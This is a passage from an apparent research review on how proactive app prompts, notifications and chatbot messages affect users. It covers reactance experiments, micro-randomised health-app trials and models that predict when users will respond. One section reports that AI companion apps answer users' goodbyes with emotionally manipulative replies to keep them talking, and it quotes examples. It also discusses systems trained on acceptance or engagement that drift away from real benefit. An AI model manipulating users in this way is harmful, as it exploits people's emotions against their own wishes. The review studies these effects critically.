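- An acceptance causes about the same benefit at every moment. This is easiest to satisfy when accepting is itself most of the benefit, as when LookOut creates an appointment that the user wanted.
- Refused and ignored prompts do no harm, and the number of prompts is either fixed or carries a realistic cost.
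- Today's prompt has little effect on tomorrow's, or the reward includes that effect.
- People accept deliberately. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a matching result for feeds: if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.
- The prompts don't change what the user wants, or change it only in ways that the user would endorse.

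These are stricter than necessary, because acceptance only has to rank the best option first. If a quarter of Omar's 21:00 acceptances caused a walk, 21:00 would produce 0.15 walks a day, the same as 12:30. Above a quarter, 21:00 would be the right choice. Acceptance would still overstate the app's benefit, but drift would be zero.

Some of the conditions are easy to check. Withholding messages at random shows whether acceptances have any effect. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest occasional surveys, which produce too little data to train a system but enough to show whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. To measure the slower effects, researchers need to follow the same people for months, and that work has hardly begun for AI assistants. Of the 13 benchmarks and studies that Tang and colleagues compared, none tracked individual users' outcomes over the long term.

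## Laboratory experiments on unwanted and badly timed advice

An unwanted 21:00 prompt from Omar's walking app does harm only if it sometimes makes him skip a walk he would otherwise have taken. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, tested whether advice can backfire like this. In four experiments, US students were often more likely to choose an attractive option when an expert advised against it than when an expert recommended it.

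### Advice that contradicts a preference

In the first experiment, 130 students read the taste scores and calorie counts of four planned granola bars. Bar C was tastier than bar B and had fewer calories, and nearly everyone preferred either C or a lighter, blander bar. The students then read a recommendation for or against B or C from either a health magazine or a stranger at a taste test in a shopping mall. Finally, they picked three bars.

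The stranger's opinion made no detectable difference. Students took an average of 2.12 C bars out of three when the magazine recommended C, and 2.71 when it advised against C. Those advised against C were also much less satisfied with the experience of choosing, at 4.7 out of 10 compared with 8.8.

If reactance explains this effect, it should depend on people having a freedom to lose. In the second experiment, 90 students read the magazine's advice about C. Some expected to receive the bars they had chosen if they won a later draw, while others expected a bar picked at random. After advice against C, 95% of the students with a real choice picked C, compared with 44% of those without one. The students with a real choice were also more confident that they had chosen correctly (9.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6).

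The third experiment added a questionnaire about how strongly people generally resent restrictions. Fitzsimons and Lehmann classed about half of the 119 students as highly reactant. When the magazine advised against C, 79% of the highly reactant students chose it, compared with 36% of the others. When it recommended C, 53% of the highly reactant students and 63% of the others chose it. The advice seems to have pushed the two groups in opposite directions, but the overall average shows no effect, because 58% of all students chose C whichever way the magazine advised. A fourth experiment, in which 99 students chose between cars, had a similar result. After advice against the best car, 92% of the highly reactant students chose it, compared with about 52% of the others.

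None of the four experiments included a group that received no recommendation. They compare one piece of advice with another, but deciding when to send a message requires comparing it with silence. Students in the first experiment seem to have disregarded the stranger's advice, so their choices provide a rough baseline. Between 59% and 69% chose C after hearing from him, compared with 93% after the magazine advised against C. That suggests a real boomerang effect, but each of these groups had only about 16 people. Fitzsimons and Lehmann also inferred reactance from choices, confidence and the personality questionnaire, rather than measuring anger or negative thoughts at the time.

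In all four experiments the advice came after people had seen the options and had a chance to form a preference. Fitzsimons and Lehmann suggest that earlier advice might feel less intrusive, but they didn't vary the timing. They also suspect that people can resist advice they agree with. Brehm gives the example of Mr Smith, who often plays golf on Sundays. When Mrs Smith announces that he must play because she needs him out of the house, he wants to potter in his workshop instead. *Don't touch that dial* cites an experiment by Reinhardt and Rossmann in which persuasive messages provoked reactance even though the recipients ostensibly stood to benefit. A prompt to go for a walk could also provoke reactance in someone who is already putting on her shoes.

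### Robots, apps and assistants

Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2010), in *The Dominant Robot*, found that threatening advice caused reactance even when it came from a robot, especially when the robot's goal conflicted with the user's. In a later online experiment, the same researchers gave people advice on saving energy with a washing machine. Adding either a picture or a short film of a robot to the text caused more reactance than the text alone. Controlling language also increased reactance, so an app that gives its reminders a face may need to word them more gently.

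Other artificial advisers have provoked little reactance. In *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026), virtual animals tried to influence how people dealt with rubbish, feeding and smartphone use. Average reactance was between 1.8 and 2.9 on a seven-point scale and did not differ significantly between the seven versions tested. These attempts may have posed only a mild threat to people's freedom to choose. In *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, people were less angry at a robot adviser with a trustworthy face, although average reactance was again low.

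Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, tested the theory's account of how advice causes reactance in a web experiment with 955 people. The two-step process the theory predicts, from perceived threat to reactance to response, fitted the data better than the alternatives.

Designers often hope that openness about AI will make its advice more acceptable. Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, showed 328 people videos of someone using eight fictitious apps. Half the participants saw an icon and text drawing attention to the AI. Independently of this, half saw explanations of its recommendations, which made four groups of 82. After each video, participants rated five statements about reactance on a scale from 1 to 5.

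On average, neither drawing attention to the AI (+0.08 points, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.18) nor giving explanations (+0.02, −0.10 to 0.14) detectably changed reactance. The kind of app mattered more. Reactance averaged 3.11 for a social media filter, 2.58 for car navigation and 2.57 for a fitness coach, the lowest of all. Explanations lowered reactance by about 0.36 points for navigation but raised it by about 0.26 for a thermostat.

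The result for explanations is more informative than the result for the AI label, because people clearly noticed the explanations, while those who saw the label rated the apps as only slightly more AI-driven than those who didn't (3.90 compared with 3.76 out of 5). More importantly, participants rated statements about how "users might" feel, so they were predicting the reaction of a stranger in a video, and we can't infer from the fitness coach's low score how Ruth will feel when her phone buzzes at 20:15.

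Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, instead asked people to imagine receiving the help themselves. They measured *self-threat*, the feeling that help calls one's competence into question, which is related to reactance but distinct from it. In one experiment, 571 US workers imagined preparing a PowerPoint presentation. In this scenario, they asked an AI assistant for help, or it offered help and waited for an answer, or it sent an unrequested draft. Self-threat averaged 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the draft. The offer and the draft both scored roughly 0.3 standard deviations above requested help, with no detectable difference between them.

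This result complicates Horvitz's advice that an uncertain program should ask before it acts. Asking may prevent a wrong action but still cause the discomfort of unrequested help. But Harari and Amir didn't vary the quality of the draft, so their result doesn't show that asking is as harmful as acting wrongly. The assistant's breezy wording ("Hey, let me help you with this") may also explain some of the effect.

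Their other experiment, with 761 workers, compared help from ChatGPT with help from a human colleague. Unrequested help was about equally threatening from either. Requesting the help reduced self-threat by 1.00 point for the colleague but by only 0.33 for ChatGPT.

### Companion apps that respond to a goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a chance to send one more message. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found goodbyes in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, a long-running chatbot, and about 12% in two other datasets. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations.

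De Freitas and colleagues had an AI model play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional manipulation to keep the user talking, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so the average across all six was 31%. The researchers leave open whether developers wrote the manipulation into the apps or it emerged from the models' training.

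The researchers then tested the effect of such replies on 1,161 adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion built for the study. They told participants to say goodbye, and Jessie responded with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those from the apps. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

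| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent after it | Messages sent after it | Intention to quit, out of 100 (separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure: complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
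| Neediness: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain farewell. The hook had the largest effect, keeping people about six times as long as the plain farewell, a difference of 82 seconds, or just over one standard deviation. The abstract's figure of "up to 14×" refers to the increase in messages, not time.

Afterwards, participants rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when Jessie replied, and how much they had wanted to continue for pleasure. Curiosity statistically explained part of the hook's effect on time, messages and words. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after each of the five manipulative replies but none of the extra time, perhaps because people wrote a quick retort before leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. De Freitas and colleagues call the anger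 "reactance-based", but they didn't measure negative thoughts or whether participants felt their freedom was threatened, so other kinds of annoyance could have contributed.

A follow-up with 1,160 people compared the hook with a plain farewell after either five or 15 minutes of conversation. The hook worked about equally well at both lengths. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. But curiosity accounted for only six or seven seconds of extra time, far less than the 82 seconds in the previous experiment. Part of the remaining effect may be due to people having to write back to hear what Jessie had promised to say.

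De Freitas and colleagues classified 250 conversations in which participants had replied to one of the manipulative messages. In 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". A system rewarded for replies would have counted that message as a success, even though replying did not mean that people wanted to stay.

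Restraint, neediness and pressure all increased people's intention to quit the imaginary app. The hook and the surprised reply had no detectable effect on that intention, although people recognised both as more manipulative than a plain farewell. A company could therefore track both engagement and intention to quit and still see little reason to remove the hook. But these participants had only read the hook, which hadn't kept them in a conversation for another minute and a half. Their stated intentions also may not predict whether real users would cancel. De Freitas (2026), in a talk also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, added that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep engaging out of curiosity, so the hook may weaken as users learn to recognise it.

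The Jessie experiment is strong evidence that the wording of a reply can keep people talking without making the conversation more enjoyable. It is weaker evidence about people who want to leave, because the participants were told to say goodbye and may have had nowhere else to be. It also doesn't show that a goodbye is an especially effective moment for such a message, since every participant received Jessie's reply at the same point and only its content varied.

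### Experiments that vary the moment

To isolate the effect of timing, an experiment must offer the same help at different moments. In *Timing Matters* (2025), some writers could use a language model from the start of a task, while others first had to come up with ideas alone. Those who began alone reported more autonomy, a stronger sense of ownership and more confidence in their creativity. Those who had the model from the start produced ideas more similar to the model's. An assistant rewarded for having its ideas accepted might therefore learn to appear early and so hinder writers who want to develop their own ideas. However, the experiment varied when help was available, not when an assistant interrupted.

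Research on interruptions is more relevant to the problem of unrequested messages. *Counting the Wait* (2026) summarises decades of studies, which confirmed the advantage of natural breaks and found that randomly timed interruptions make work feel more demanding. It also describes an experiment in which adding half a second to each action in a data analysis tool led people to explore less of the data and make fewer observations. Their performance remained lower after the delay was removed.

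In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), however, participants judged the timing of a suggestion by whether it fitted what they were trying to do, rather than by what had triggered it. A pause in typing could mean a writer is stuck or has just had a good idea. Participants also found suggestions less intrusive when they appeared at the side of the screen and faded away.

Presentation may help explain an apparent conflict with Harari and Amir's results. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) found no decline in writers' sense of ownership from unrequested suggestions, although the researchers had expected one. They suggest that people felt free to reject these suggestions because they had put no effort into asking for them. Requested and unrequested suggestions also appeared in the same place, and writers often couldn't tell them apart. The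 result is therefore reassuring about quiet suggestions, but it is much weaker evidence about pop-ups that openly offer help.

What a study measures matters as much as when the advice is given. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) reports that, over two weeks, 18 people accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate. This result is partly circular because the participants judged the moments themselves, and it shows a difference in acceptance, not in benefit.

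*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) uses a stricter measure. The researchers observed 18 people working with three versions of an AI programming assistant and analysed 1,004 interactions. They counted a disruption when someone turned their attention to an unrequested action by the AI, found it unhelpful and interruptive, and dismissed or undid it. This captures lost attention better than a count of dismissals does. However, it misses suggestions that people accept but that leave them worse off, such as Ruth's 16:30 prompt, which led to a walk and an evening of unfinished work.

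### From minutes to weeks

Random assignment lets researchers conclude that a message caused a feeling or choice, but most of these experiments ended within minutes. Jessie's users could stay for at most ten minutes after saying goodbye, and the students received the magazine's advice only once. A health app may send several prompts a day for months. Its users might become angrier with each prompt or stop noticing them, and an experiment that sends one message can't show which. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) notes that relatively little research has examined how proactive dialogue systems affect mental burden over extended use.

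Participants in laboratory experiments also can't easily avoid an unwanted message. They agree to take part, usually for money or course credit, and have to read the advice before they can finish. App users can mute notifications or delete the app, so the most irritated may stop seeing prompts before researchers can measure the effect of the next one.

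## Micro-randomised trials of prompts and their fading effects

In a micro-randomised trial, participants go about their daily lives, and each is randomly assigned to receive a message or no message at every decision point. This may happen hundreds of times per participant over several weeks, so researchers can compare the effect of a prompt on the first day with the effect of a similar prompt on the fortieth.

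### How the design works

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2022) explains the method through HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. The app's designers considered having a decision point every waking minute, but earlier data showed that people's step counts varied most around commuting, lunch, mid-afternoon and after dinner. They settled on five a day, and each participant set the exact times.

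At each decision point the app checks *availability*, meaning whether a message would be appropriate. HeartSteps treated people as unavailable if they might be driving, if they were walking or had stopped within the last 90 seconds, or if they had switched suggestions off, for up to eight hours at a time. The app sends nothing to unavailable people, and those moments don't count towards the estimated effect.

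The app then randomises everyone else. HeartSteps sent a walking suggestion with probability 0.3, an "anti-sedentary" suggestion (to stretch, for example) with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. That comes to three a day. The team had wanted two, but in a pilot about one a day went unseen because people had left their phones in a bag or coat pocket.

The last element is the proximal outcome, which for HeartSteps was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The team thought 15 minutes might give people too little time to act, while over an hour their other walking could hide the effect of a very short burst of movement. The analysis estimates the uplift from sending a message as the average outcome after a message minus the average outcome after no message.

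Because the trial assigned messages to moments at random, the moments with and without one should be alike in weather, mood and workload. Researchers can calculate the effect over the whole trial, for each day separately, or only for moments when people were at home. If the effect shrinks from week to week, the prompts are becoming less effective. A cold spell that keeps everybody indoors would lower average activity both with and without a message, so it wouldn't by itself look like fading.

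Steps taken just before a decision point help predict the steps afterwards, but an earlier prompt may have caused some of them. Standard multilevel models can then misestimate the effect of prompts, however much data the trial collects. Qian and colleagues recommend weighted and centred least squares, which stays reliable even if the researchers' model of unprompted walking is wrong, as long as they have modelled the effect of prompts correctly.

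The comparison can miss harm caused by fatigue. Suppose Omar used to take 300 steps in a typical half hour, but constant prompting has annoyed him so much that he now takes 250. A prompt still adds 30. Researchers would compare 280 steps after a prompt with 250 after no prompt and report a gain of 30, although Omar walks less than he did before he installed the app. The difference doesn't show this decline because earlier prompts lowered both numbers equally.

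For a related reason, each estimate applies only to the schedule people were on. Qian and colleagues contrast one message every other day with four a day. People on the heavier schedule might be so worn out that one more message does nothing, while it still works under the lighter one. Qian and colleagues call the estimated effect a *causal excursion effect* because it describes a single departure from the existing schedule. Researchers can also estimate delayed effects, such as how today's prompt changes steps over the next few days, and these estimates would include some of the harm to Omar.

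A gain in the half hour after a prompt does not establish a gain in health either. Qian and colleagues note that the gain may be too small to matter, or the theory linking it to health may be wrong. People who walk after a prompt may also walk less later in the day. Ordinary randomised trials, which assign each person once to a programme or a comparison group, are better suited to measuring long-term results. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* presents them as complementary to micro-randomised trials.

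### The first HeartSteps trial

Klasnja, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, tested HeartSteps for six weeks and analysed data from 37 adults, each with up to 210 decision points. On average, a suggestion increased steps in the next 30 minutes by 14% (95% confidence interval −1% to 31%). Walking suggestions increased steps by 24%, while anti-sedentary suggestions had no detectable effect. Step counts are a poor measure of whether people followed the anti-sedentary advice, because someone can stretch their arms without taking a step.

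The average conceals a steep decline. According to the analysis by Qian and colleagues, a suggestion raised the step count by 66% on the first day but by only 16% halfway through the trial. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the effect:

log effect = 0.507 − 0.018 × days since the start

The confidence interval for the daily decline runs from 0.006 to 0.031, so the fading is unlikely to be due to chance, although its speed is uncertain. The fitted line reaches zero after about four weeks, and by the last day it implies that suggestions reduced walking by about 21%. An effect that dropped quickly and then levelled off just above zero could produce much the same line, so the negative estimate does not establish harm.

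Walking suggestions also seemed to work better when people were at home or at work than elsewhere. The ratio of steps with a suggestion to steps without one was an estimated 1.5 times as large at home or work, but the interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.1, and this was one of several exploratory comparisons. In the team's next trial, an algorithm sent fewer suggestions to anyone whose response was weakening.

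HeartSteps also illustrates how a log of taps can miss a prompt's effect on walking. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reused the data but excluded everyone who had never interacted with the app, which left 27 of the 37 people. If a policy had been rewarded for taps, every prompt to the other ten would have counted as a failure, even if it got them walking.

### Trials that count app use

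Many trials measure whether a notification gets people to open or use the app. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) studied Drink Less, a British app for people who drink heavily and want to cut down. At 8 p.m. each day for 30 days, the app randomised 349 new users to the standard reminder to fill in their drinking diary (30%), one of 30 new messages (30%), or nothing (40%).

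People opened the app within an hour on 13.1% of evenings when they received the standard reminder, 12.2% when they received a new message and 3.6% when they received no notification. After adjustment, a notification made opening the app in that hour about 3.5 times as likely. Over the following 24 hours, people opened the app on about 35% of days with a notification and 28% of days without. Before adjustment, a notification added about nine openings per hundred evenings in the first hour but fewer than seven over the whole day, so roughly a quarter of the extra openings seem to have replaced later ones.

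Bell and colleagues also assigned some users to receive the standard reminder every day at 11 a.m. and others to receive no notifications at all. They counted a user as disengaged at the start of the first seven days in a row without use. The median user lasted 11 days with daily reminders, 11 days in the micro-randomised group and 7 days with no notifications. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reminders drove people away, but the differences could easily be chance, because the researchers had planned for 400 people in each of these two groups and recruited 121 and 98.

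It is unknown whether the extra openings led to less drinking. Users left many diary entries blank or filled in several days at once, and Bell and colleagues judged the records too noisy to use.

Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues (2018), in *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?*, analysed 1,255 users of JOOL, a commercial workplace well-being app, over 89 days. At most once a day, at one of six times, the app randomly either sent a notification or did not, with equal probability. Users were 3.9% more likely to record their behaviour and feelings in the next 24 hours if they were sent a message than if they were not (95% confidence interval 1% to 8%). This outcome is only slightly stricter than opening the app, because JOOL required everyone who opened it to complete those ratings first.

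The effect was 8.7% at weekends and 2.5% on weekdays, and peaked at 11.8% at 12:30 p.m. on weekends. This is weak evidence for timing prompts for weekend lunchtimes to increase app use, because the difference between weekends and weekdays could be due to chance, and nobody measured whether weekend entries helped users more than weekday ones.

*Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, January 2026) reports a trial that measured both app use and behaviour. The trial followed 287 people with high blood pressure for up to six months, with four decision points a day. At each one, the app had a 25% chance of sending a notification about either walking or choosing food with less salt. The data cover 187,517 decision points.

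Notifications about food roughly doubled the chance that people used the app in the next hour (+96%) and more than doubled their searches for low-sodium foods (+113%). But the notifications did not increase the number of lower-sodium choices people recorded over the next 24 hours (−7%, interval −17% to +4%). Notifications about walking increased steps in the next hour by an estimated 1% (interval −2% to +4%).

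This is the clearest case in these trials of acceptance rising without a matching change in behaviour. In a system rewarded for app use, the food notifications would have counted as a great success. However, Golbus and colleagues chose the app-use measures after the trial, and they relied on people to record their own food choices, so some improvements may have gone unrecorded.

The app as a whole did seem to change behaviour. Golbus and colleagues ran the notifications inside a larger trial, in which a comparison group received a blood pressure monitor and a smartwatch but no app. After six months the app group walked 489 more steps a day than the comparison group and consumed 285 milligrams less sodium, about 9% of their starting intake. Systolic blood pressure, however, fell no further in the app group than in the comparison group. The notifications may have brought people into the app,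 where its goals and feedback helped them over time, or people may have learned something from them that took longer than a day to show. The app might also have worked as well without notifications, and the data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

The walking result also limits how far the HeartSteps finding generalises, because the upper end of its interval, 4%, is well below the 14% average in HeartSteps. But the participants in the newer trial already walked about 7,400 steps a day, and the researchers counted steps over an hour, a window the HeartSteps team had avoided as too noisy. Among the less active participants, notifications did increase steps by about 4%.

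Evidence on whole programmes is also mixed. Hsu and colleagues note that one meta-analysis found just-in-time adaptive interventions more effective than waiting lists and alternative treatments, while systematic reviews of programmes for physical activity and substance use found limited evidence that the programmes work. Each review defined these interventions differently, so the reviews were partly assessing different things.

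### Medical interns and messages that did harm

*Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) reports a 26-week trial within the Intern Health Study. The 1,565 participants were American doctors in their first year of training, when rates of depression rise sharply. Each week the app randomly assigned every intern to messages about mood, activity or sleep, or to no messages. In a week with messages, it sent one on about half the days. The outcomes were the week's average self-rated mood, steps and sleep. A weekly average can capture a drop in walking the day after a prompt, which a half-hour count can't.

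What the messages did depended on how the previous week had gone:

| Previous week's daily average | Estimated effect of a week of messages |
|---|---|
| Mood of 3 | Mood rises by 0.19 points |
| Mood of 9 | Mood falls by 0.12 points |
| 5,625 steps | 165 more steps a day |
| 12,100 steps | 60 fewer steps a day |
| 5 hours of sleep | 8 more minutes a night |
| 8 hours of sleep | 5 fewer minutes a night |

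NeCamp and colleagues compared interns who received messages after an unusually good week with interns who received none after a similarly good week. Both groups would tend to have a more ordinary week next, so that tendency can't explain these results.

The evidence of harm is stronger for mood than for steps or sleep. When the researchers allowed for a curved relationship, the effects on steps and sleep after good weeks were close to zero instead of negative. The result for steps also depended on how they filled in missing data. For mood, they found a small negative effect even when they averaged over all weeks. This is consistent with their suggestion to send messages only when the previous week's mood averaged below 7. The median was 7.33, so by that rule interns would have been better off without messages in more than half of their weeks.

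It is unclear why a friendly message would lower a cheerful person's mood. One of the mood messages told interns that the average intern's mood drops by 7.5% after the year begins, which may have been discouraging. But messages about activity and sleep followed the same pattern, so discouraging statistics about mood can't be the whole explanation. Reactance is another possible explanation, but nobody measured it.

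*Engagement With a Remote Symptom-Tracking Platform Among Participants With Major Depressive Disorder* describes a partly similar trial of an app for tracking substance use. Showing users charts of their own data made them 2% less likely overall to report the next time, but 36% more likely if they had missed the previous report. In both trials, messages helped people who had fallen behind. A policy tuned for acceptance may instead learn to contact people who are already keeping up, because they are the ones who answer.

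The interns' gains were small even after bad weeks, and NeCamp and colleagues found no effect on long-term mental health. They recommend testing their cut-offs in further trials before anyone uses them widely.

### How strong is the evidence for fatigue?

The trials differ in how many messages they sent, how long they ran, and whether the effect faded. The weekly figures below are based on the planned probabilities of sending a message, so they don't account for times when people were unavailable.

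| Trial | Messages a week | Length | Outcome | Average effect | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klasnja and colleagues | About 21 | 6 weeks | Steps in 30 minutes | +14% | Fell from +66% on day one to +16% halfway |
| Golbus and colleagues | About 7, half of them about food | 6 months | App use within an hour of a food message | +96% | Fell, but stayed clearly positive |
| Bell and colleagues | About 4 | 30 days | Opening the app within an hour | 3.5 times as likely | No detectable change |
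| Bidargaddi and colleagues | At most 3 or 4 | 89 days | Self-monitoring within 24 hours | +4% | No detectable change |
| NeCamp and colleagues | 2 or 3 | 26 weeks | Weekly mood, steps and sleep | Small, negative for mood | No strong evidence of change |

The effect on steps faded clearly in the trial that sent the most messages, which is consistent with intervention fatigue. The pattern is weak, though, because there are only five trials and they differ in their users, content and outcomes.

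The trials that detected no fading are weak evidence against it. In the JOOL and intern trials, the average effects were so small that they had little room to fade. The effect in Drink Less was large, but Bell and colleagues had planned to randomise 1,200 people to study its decline and managed only 350. They estimated that the effect shrank by 0.7% a day, with an interval from a 2.5% daily fall to a 1.2% daily rise. Over the month, that allows for anything from the effect halving to its growing by about 40%. On the same scale, the HeartSteps effect shrank by about 1.8% a day, which is within the Drink Less interval, so the two trials don't contradict each other. Drink Less does count against very rapid fading, such as the decline of about 9% a day that the researchers had planned for.

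Reporting effects as ratios can also hide a decline. Suppose, without a notification, 8% of users open an app in a given hour at the start of a month and only 2% at the end, because many have lost interest. If a notification always makes opening 3.5 times as likely, the rates with one are 28% and 7%. A hundred notifications then produce 20 extra openings at the start of the month and five at the end, although the ratio hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, but loss of interest on this scale is realistic. Across the three Drink Less groups, 68% of users had disengaged by day 23.

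### Habituation, dropout and goals already reached

Habituation, as well as fatigue, could explain an effect that fades. Bell and colleagues could test this on a small scale because notifications had also been randomised the evening before. A notification made users 3.6 times as likely to open the app if they had received none the previous evening, and 3.4 times as likely if they had received one. The difference could easily be due to chance, and one extra message is very little additional exposure.

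If prompts fade because they become familiar, 30 varied messages should keep their effect longer than one repeated reminder. In Drink Less, the estimated effect of the repeated reminder fell by 1.1% a day and that of the varied messages by 0.3%. This difference is consistent with habituation, but the trial was too small to confirm it. The interns' app alternated between tips and summaries of their own data, and on average it didn't repeat a message for 16 weeks. This variety may have helped to prevent fading, though the effect was small to begin with.

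Dropout can bias estimates of fading in either direction. JOOL users who disabled notifications were counted as unavailable until they turned them back on, so the estimate left out the people most likely to be fed up. As they leave, the remaining users may appear not to tire of prompts. But if people stop looking at their phones and the app still counts them as available, the average effect falls even though those still reading respond as strongly as before.

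This is a particular risk in long trials. In the blood pressure trial, a quarter of participants contributed 25 days or fewer of a possible 173, so estimates for the later months mostly describe the people who stayed. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* selected ten participants from HeartSteps II, a year-long successor to the first trial, partly because they had less than 40% of key data missing. Such analyses can describe how committed users change over a year, but not how many other people gave up because of the prompts.

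The most hopeful explanation is that people no longer need the messages. Golbus and colleagues suggest that participants may have opened the app less over time because they had learned to choose lower-sodium food without it, but consider habituation equally possible. The intern trial suggests how success could look like fatigue. If messages help after bad weeks and do nothing after good ones, their average effect will fall as a programme produces more good weeks.

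If prompts lose their effect because people have formed a walking habit, people should walk more in the half hours without a prompt than they did at the start of the trial. If they are merely tired of prompts, they shouldn't. Step counters already record the data needed to check this. But randomising when prompts are sent doesn't balance the early and late parts of the trial, so a change in the weather or a new job could also explain a difference. Separating these explanations requires a comparison group that never received prompts.

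Fatigue is easier to test by randomising people to different numbers of messages for weeks at a time. Qian and colleagues describe such a trial in BariFit, a 120-day programme for people who have had weight-loss surgery. Half the participants were due to receive a step goal every morning, and the other half had a day off from goals about once a week. The outcome was average daily steps over the whole four months, so it would reflect any walking people gave up out of annoyance, which comparing single moments misses.

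Step counts don't measure how people felt about being prompted. *Improving Affective Associations With Physical Activity via a Message-Based mHealth Intervention (WalkToJoy)* describes a six-week study that randomised walking suggestions and measured steps over the next four hours, as well as participants' feelings during daily reflections. Asking about feelings each day while varying the number of messages could help distinguish people who have tired of the prompts from people who no longer need them.

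## Field studies that predict when people will respond

Some field researchers use a phone's sensors to predict when people will answer, so that an app can send its messages then instead of at random times. The most informative examples are two linked studies of Ally, a chatbot that coaches people to walk more.

### The first Ally study

Künzler, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the State-of-Receptivity for mHealth Interventions*, followed 189 customers of a Swiss health insurer for six weeks. Each day a chatbot called Ally gave them a step goal, set at the 60th percentile of their own step counts over the previous nine days. Ally started a conversation about the goal between 8 and 10 a.m., and another at 8 p.m. about whether they had reached it. On a random half of days, it also started a conversation about their progress at a random time between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m.

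Every conversation began with a bare greeting, such as "Good evening" and the person's name, and Ally sent nothing more until the person replied. The researchers measured receptivity at each greeting in three ways:

- *Just-in-time response*: whether the person replied within ten minutes.
- *Response delay*: how long they took to reply.
- *Conversation engagement*: whether they sent at least two replies within the ten minutes.

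iPhone users eventually answered 72% of greetings, but only 21% within ten minutes, and they engaged in conversation after 16%. For Android users the figures were 81%, 25% and 20%. The ten-minute limit comes from research on ordinary phone notifications, and it classes most of the greetings that people did answer as badly timed. Künzler and colleagues also left out 14 people who had answered very few messages, so these rates are somewhat flattering.

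iPhone and Android users were both most likely to reply quickly between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. They were also more likely to reply quickly if the phone was unlocked or they had used it in the last few minutes. They sent fewer quick replies when the battery was fully charged, probably because the phone had been sitting on its charger. iPhone users replied more on Wi-Fi and when walking rather than still. Android users replied less when something, such as a pocket, covered the phone's proximity sensor, and when they were at places they visited regularly other than home and work.

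The effect of the time of day is hard to interpret because each part of the day had its own kind of message. Künzler and colleagues assume that the topic didn't matter, since every conversation opened with a greeting. But after a week most people would know that an assessment of their steps followed the 8 p.m. greeting. The daytime greeting was also rarer and less predictable than the others, so people may have been less tired of it. In another app, described in *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (2025), acceptance was highest in the evening, when Ally's iPhone users were least likely to reply quickly.

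### How good were the predictions?

Künzler and colleagues trained models to predict quick replies and scored them with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of predicted quick replies that happen) and *recall* (the share of actual quick replies that the model predicts).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On iPhones, a baseline that predicted replies at random, at the rate people actually replied, scored about 0.21. A model that used only context scored 0.31, and adding age, gender and personality raised this to 0.36. On Android phones, context alone improved the score by 51%, and the abstract's gain of "up to 77%" also includes those personal traits.

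Suppose Ally sends 1,000 greetings and people answer 212 of them within ten minutes. The better iPhone model, with a precision of 0.38, would pick out about 190 greetings, of which people would answer about 72 within ten minutes. If 190 greetings were picked at random, that number would be about 40. The model therefore does better than chance, but it misses two-thirds of the quick replies.

F1 is a poor measure of how useful that information is. A rule that predicted a quick reply to every greeting would be useless for choosing a moment, yet it would have a precision of 0.21, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.35. That F1 beats the context-only model's and nearly matches the better model's. Precision is more relevant to a timing policy, and here it rose by 80% over the baseline. But part of that gain came from age and personality, which help predict who replies quickly. They don't change during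 the day, so they can't help an app predict when a particular user will reply quickly.

### Putting the models to work

Mishra, Künzler and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment*, used models to choose when to send messages. They recruited 83 iPhone users through Facebook advertisements for a three-week study. They said the study was about how context affects physical activity, so that participants would respond to the messages naturally.

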